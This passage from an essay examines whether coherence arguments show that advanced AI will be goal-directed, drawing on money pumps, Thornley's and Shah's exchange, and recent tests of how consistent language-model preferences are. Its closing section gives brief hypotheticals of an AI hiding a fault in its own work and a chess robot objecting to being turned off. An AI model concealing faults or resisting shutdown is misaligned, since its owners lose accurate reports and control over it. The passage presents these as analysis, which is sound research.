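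The incentive shrinks faster when there is no opponent. Suppose an agent can accept or refuse a million one-dollar bets at random prices between zero and one dollar, and its credence in each proposition is too high by 0.01. It chooses wrongly only when the price falls between the right probability and its credence. This happens about once in a hundred bets, and each mistake costs half a cent on average, so the total loss is about 50 dollars. Halving the error cuts the loss to 12.50 dollars. An opponent who could choose the bets, with the same total stakes, could take 10,000 dollars from an agent whose distance to coherence was 0.01.

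Omohundro can reply that a self-improving AI would consider possible opponents as well as the ones it has met. But it would still have to weigh each possible loss by how likely it is, and Omohundro himself makes an exception for incoherence that would take too many resources to repair. The AI could also put the same effort into making better forecasts or detecting fraud, and even a perfectly coherent agent can be deceived.

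Becoming coherent may carry risks. Armstrong and colleagues point out that an agent which rewrites its goals as a utility function may leave something out. If it then maximises expected utility, it would sacrifice the missing value entirely for the smallest gain in anything the function includes. An agent that understands itself poorly could reasonably prefer to keep losing small sums rather than become coherent.

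They also use people as a counterexample to Omohundro, since people have goals but seldom try to become expected utility maximisers. This is weaker evidence because people can't edit their own minds, while an AI might be able to. Developers can also push a system towards coherence even if nobody exploits it, as Dragonevskiy did by training small models against a calculated opponent.

### Avoiding losses without becoming coherent

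The first of the three claims has problems too. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) found that none of the theorems that writers on AI safety cite for it proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility, but does not concern losses. The Dutch book theorems concern losses but constrain only credences. The complete class theorem connects expected utility with avoiding policies that are worse than some alternative, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

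In a comment on Thornley's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that every theorem has assumptions, and offered a simple theorem of the kind Thornley had said didn't exist. Let $A(i,j)$ be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation $i$ to situation $j$, which is negative if the agent would have to be paid. If these amounts never add up to a positive total over a series of moves that ends where it began, a trader can't profit by leading the agent in a circle, and the agent's strict preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that its conclusion is much weaker than expected utility maximisation.

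A graded version of Shah's theorem shows how much weaker. Suppose there are finitely many situations and no round trip earns the trader more than $\delta$ per trade on average. Then some utility function $U$, measured in dollars, satisfies

$$A(i,j) \;\le\; U(j) - U(i) + \delta \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } j.$$

To construct it, let $U(j)$ be the highest total, over all routes ending at $j$, of what the agent would pay minus $\delta$ for each trade. A highest total exists because, after subtracting $\delta$ for each trade, a round trip never adds anything. Extending the best route to $i$ by one more trade gives a route to $j$, so $U(j)$ is at least $U(i) + A(i,j) - \delta$, which rearranges to the inequality. Conversely, if the inequality holds, the utilities cancel on any round trip and the trader earns at most $\delta$ per trade.

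So an agent that loses little never overpays by much, relative to some utility function. But the inequality doesn't limit how much the agent may underpay. An agent that demanded a million dollars for any trade could never lose money on a round trip, but it would miss almost every chance to improve its position. An agent with inconsistent preferences can therefore protect itself without making them consistent. It can lower every price it would pay by $\delta$, though it then gives up some worthwhile trades.

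An agent with incomplete preferences can also avoid losses without maximising expected utility. The person who couldn't rank the jobs in Oslo and Lima could keep the 100-dollar bonus by refusing any option worse than one already turned down. Thornley proves that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

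Suppose the agent turns down A to choose later between B and C. The policy forbids B only if B is worse than A. Forbidding B would push the agent against its preferences only if C, the remaining option, were worse than B. C would then also be worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that both later options were worse than A, so it would not have turned A down.

Shah and Thornley came to agree about most of this. Shah still thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was odd, but agreed that no such argument shows that an agent must have complete preferences. Gustafsson does argue that rationality requires complete preferences. Thornley distinguishes this claim from a prediction that AI systems will meet the requirement, and the policy lets an agent do without complete preferences.

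The second graded claim fails badly here. The agent loses nothing to money pumps, whether the gap between Oslo and Lima is a hundred dollars or a million, but no utility function fits its preferences. Its choices also depend on its past. If it gave up Oslo plus the bonus to get Lima, it will refuse to switch to Oslo without the bonus, whereas an agent with the same preferences that started with Lima might accept. To predict its choices, we need to know what it has turned down, while a ranking is enough for an agent with complete preferences, except when options tie.

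### Coherent about what?

Shah had earlier raised a different objection, which Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is directed at a goal. An agent can therefore maximise a utility function without pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense. The first premise is true because a utility function can apply to whole histories, so for any agent we can write one that gives the highest score to exactly what the agent did.

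In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace uses the comparison of a traveller who flies out and back. The traveller ends up at home with less money, but the airline hasn't pumped money out of them if they wanted the trip. The driver between Memphis, New York and Chicago wastes petrol if it cares only about which city it is in, but not if it enjoys the drive.

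Measuring the degree of incoherence has the same problem. The degree depends on which differences between outcomes we allow the agent to care about. Describing outcomes more finely can lower it but never raise it, because any utility function over the coarse outcomes can also be defined over the finer ones. If the outcomes are complete histories, no observed behaviour is incoherent to any degree. Another difficulty is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns an agent's preferences at one moment, including preferences between gambles that nobody will ever offer it, whereas an observer sees only one series of choices over time and has to assume that the preferences behind them stayed the same.

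In the hospital example, Yudkowsky deals with this by stipulating that the administrator wants to save lives and doesn't care about money for its own sake. We can then tell when the administrator is wasting money, but most of the predictive power comes from the stipulation.

Shah concludes that the case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI systems will have goals, and thinks there are plausible arguments for this. Grace accepts that maximising expected utility is compatible with any behaviour, but argues that pressure towards coherence still moves agents towards goals. This is plausible for an agent that already cares about results but undermines its own efforts. For example, a driver who wants to be in a particular city but works against that aim would be better at getting there if the conflict were removed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced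 AI?* notes that an entity without preferences that its own choices could frustrate would not face this pressure.

### How consistent are models' preferences?

Some tests of language models find nearly consistent preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models choose between investment portfolios. The models' transitivity scores, where 1 means no cycles, ranged from 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B to 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models and Llama 3.1 70B. The models also scored highly on completeness, though a model that always picks one of two portfolios may still be unable to rank them. To find out, one would have to add a small bonus to one portfolio and see whether the choices changed.

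The same models violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding a third option shouldn't change the relative odds of choosing the first two. Models that always made a choice also did not necessarily treat two identical portfolios alike.

Preferences were less orderly in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). Seven open-weight models repeatedly judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people in the path of a runaway car to sacrifice, which of two cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each category had 50 items.

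A model's answers vary when it is asked the same question again, so a few cycles could be due to chance. Chawla and colleagues therefore tested a condition that must hold if choices come from a single score for each item plus independent random noise. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as either. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the violations were larger than a single noisy ranking could explain. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations persisted when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording of the question and the order of the options fixed.

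Their explanation is that a model may draw on several consistent rankings. Suppose it answers each question using one of three rankings chosen at random: A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B. It will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. In the same way, the majority preferences of three voters can form a cycle even though each voter's opinions are consistent.

This model of choice needed between 1.00 and 4.89 rankings, weighted by how often it used each. One ranking was enough in eight of the 28 combinations. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes. OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five for the populations of cities, a question with a correct answer, so several rankings need not mean several sets of values. The highest figures are the least certain, because in tests on artificial data the method recovered up to four rankings well but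 did worse with five.

An agent that has a single ranking of its options but follows it noisily can pass every test for cyclic preferences and still lose money to a money pump. Suppose an agent picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, and a charge of one cent doesn't affect its choice. If a trader keeps offering to swap whichever option the agent holds for the other, the agent will soon pay a cent to get A and, after about ten more offers, another cent to get B. The trader can repeat this for as long as the agent keeps choosing this way.

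Preferences that are consistent in one kind of test may not guide what a model does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities, or adopting different policies. They fitted a utility ranking to each model's choices in each of four domains. The rankings predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back, and never less than 88.9 per cent.

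They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. The prompts described each task as a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models compared pairs of entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | Comparisons won by the first |
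|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Funds a harmful cause | Mentions no cause | 40.5% |

The models did better work when the prompt urged them to, so a lack of room to improve doesn't explain the result in the first row. The sponsor's cause also had some effect, since the models did worse work when it was harmful. But they didn't reliably do better work for outcomes they ranked high. The 95 per cent interval for the first row runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so there may still be a small effect. The coherence theorems don't rule out this gap between rankings and effort, because they apply to the choices an agent actually faces, and the models never had to choose which outcome to work hard for.

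Asking about prices can also reveal inconsistencies that don't show up in choices between items. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compares models' answers about items with their answers about offers that pair an item with a price. The two sets of answers disagree, which they wouldn't if both came from one stable utility function. The models in that study were inferring a person's preferences from a description, so the failure concerns their judgment about someone else's values as well as their own consistency.

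### Predicting what a nearly coherent agent will do

Even if we know that an agent is nearly coherent, slight errors can reverse its choice between nearly equal options, so we can predict its choice only when the options differ widely in expected utility. To make those predictions, we also have to know which coherent credences and utility function the agent is close to.

Omohundro's more specific predictions concern choices in which he expects one option to be much better for the agent than the others. A robot that wants to win as many chess games as possible wins none after someone turns it off, so a small error in its calculations won't make it indifferent to being turned off. But the difference between the options is large because of the robot's goal, not its coherence. A coherent robot that cared only about the current game might have no reason to object to being turned off once the game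 was over.

When an agent only slightly prefers one option to another, it loses little by choosing either, but the choice may matter a great deal to other people. Suppose an AI prefers reporting a fault in its own work to hiding it by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. If its valuations may be off by 0.01, we can't tell which it will do. If it hides the fault, it loses at most 0.001 by its own standards, but its owners may lose everything that depended on the report.

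When the stakes are very large, even a tiny error in an agent's credences can change its decision. Suppose a project would earn $1 million but has some chance of causing $500 billion of damage. An agent that cares only about expected money will go ahead if its credence in the disaster is one in a million, because the expected damage is $500,000. If its credence is three in a million, the expected damage is $1.5 million, and it will refuse. Those credences differ by 0.000002, far less than any measurement of a language model's coherence could detect.

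Yudkowsky suggests that we might treat a powerful AI as coherent even if it isn't, because any inconsistency too hard for it to remove will also be too hard for us to see. This argument works for predictions that depend on only a few propositions. If an opponent who can bet on only three propositions at a time can't guarantee a profit, the agent's credences within each group of three are coherent, so we can treat the agent as coherent when a prediction depends only on those three.

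Assuming coherence gives the wrong prediction for the engineer with the three transmitters, whose credences look coherent when checked two at a time. Someone who thought the credences were coherent as a whole would expect the engineer to give at least one pair of transmitters a probability of one third or more of sharing a channel. They would therefore expect the engineer to buy at least one 100-dollar filter to prevent 1,000 dollars of damage, but the engineer buys none.
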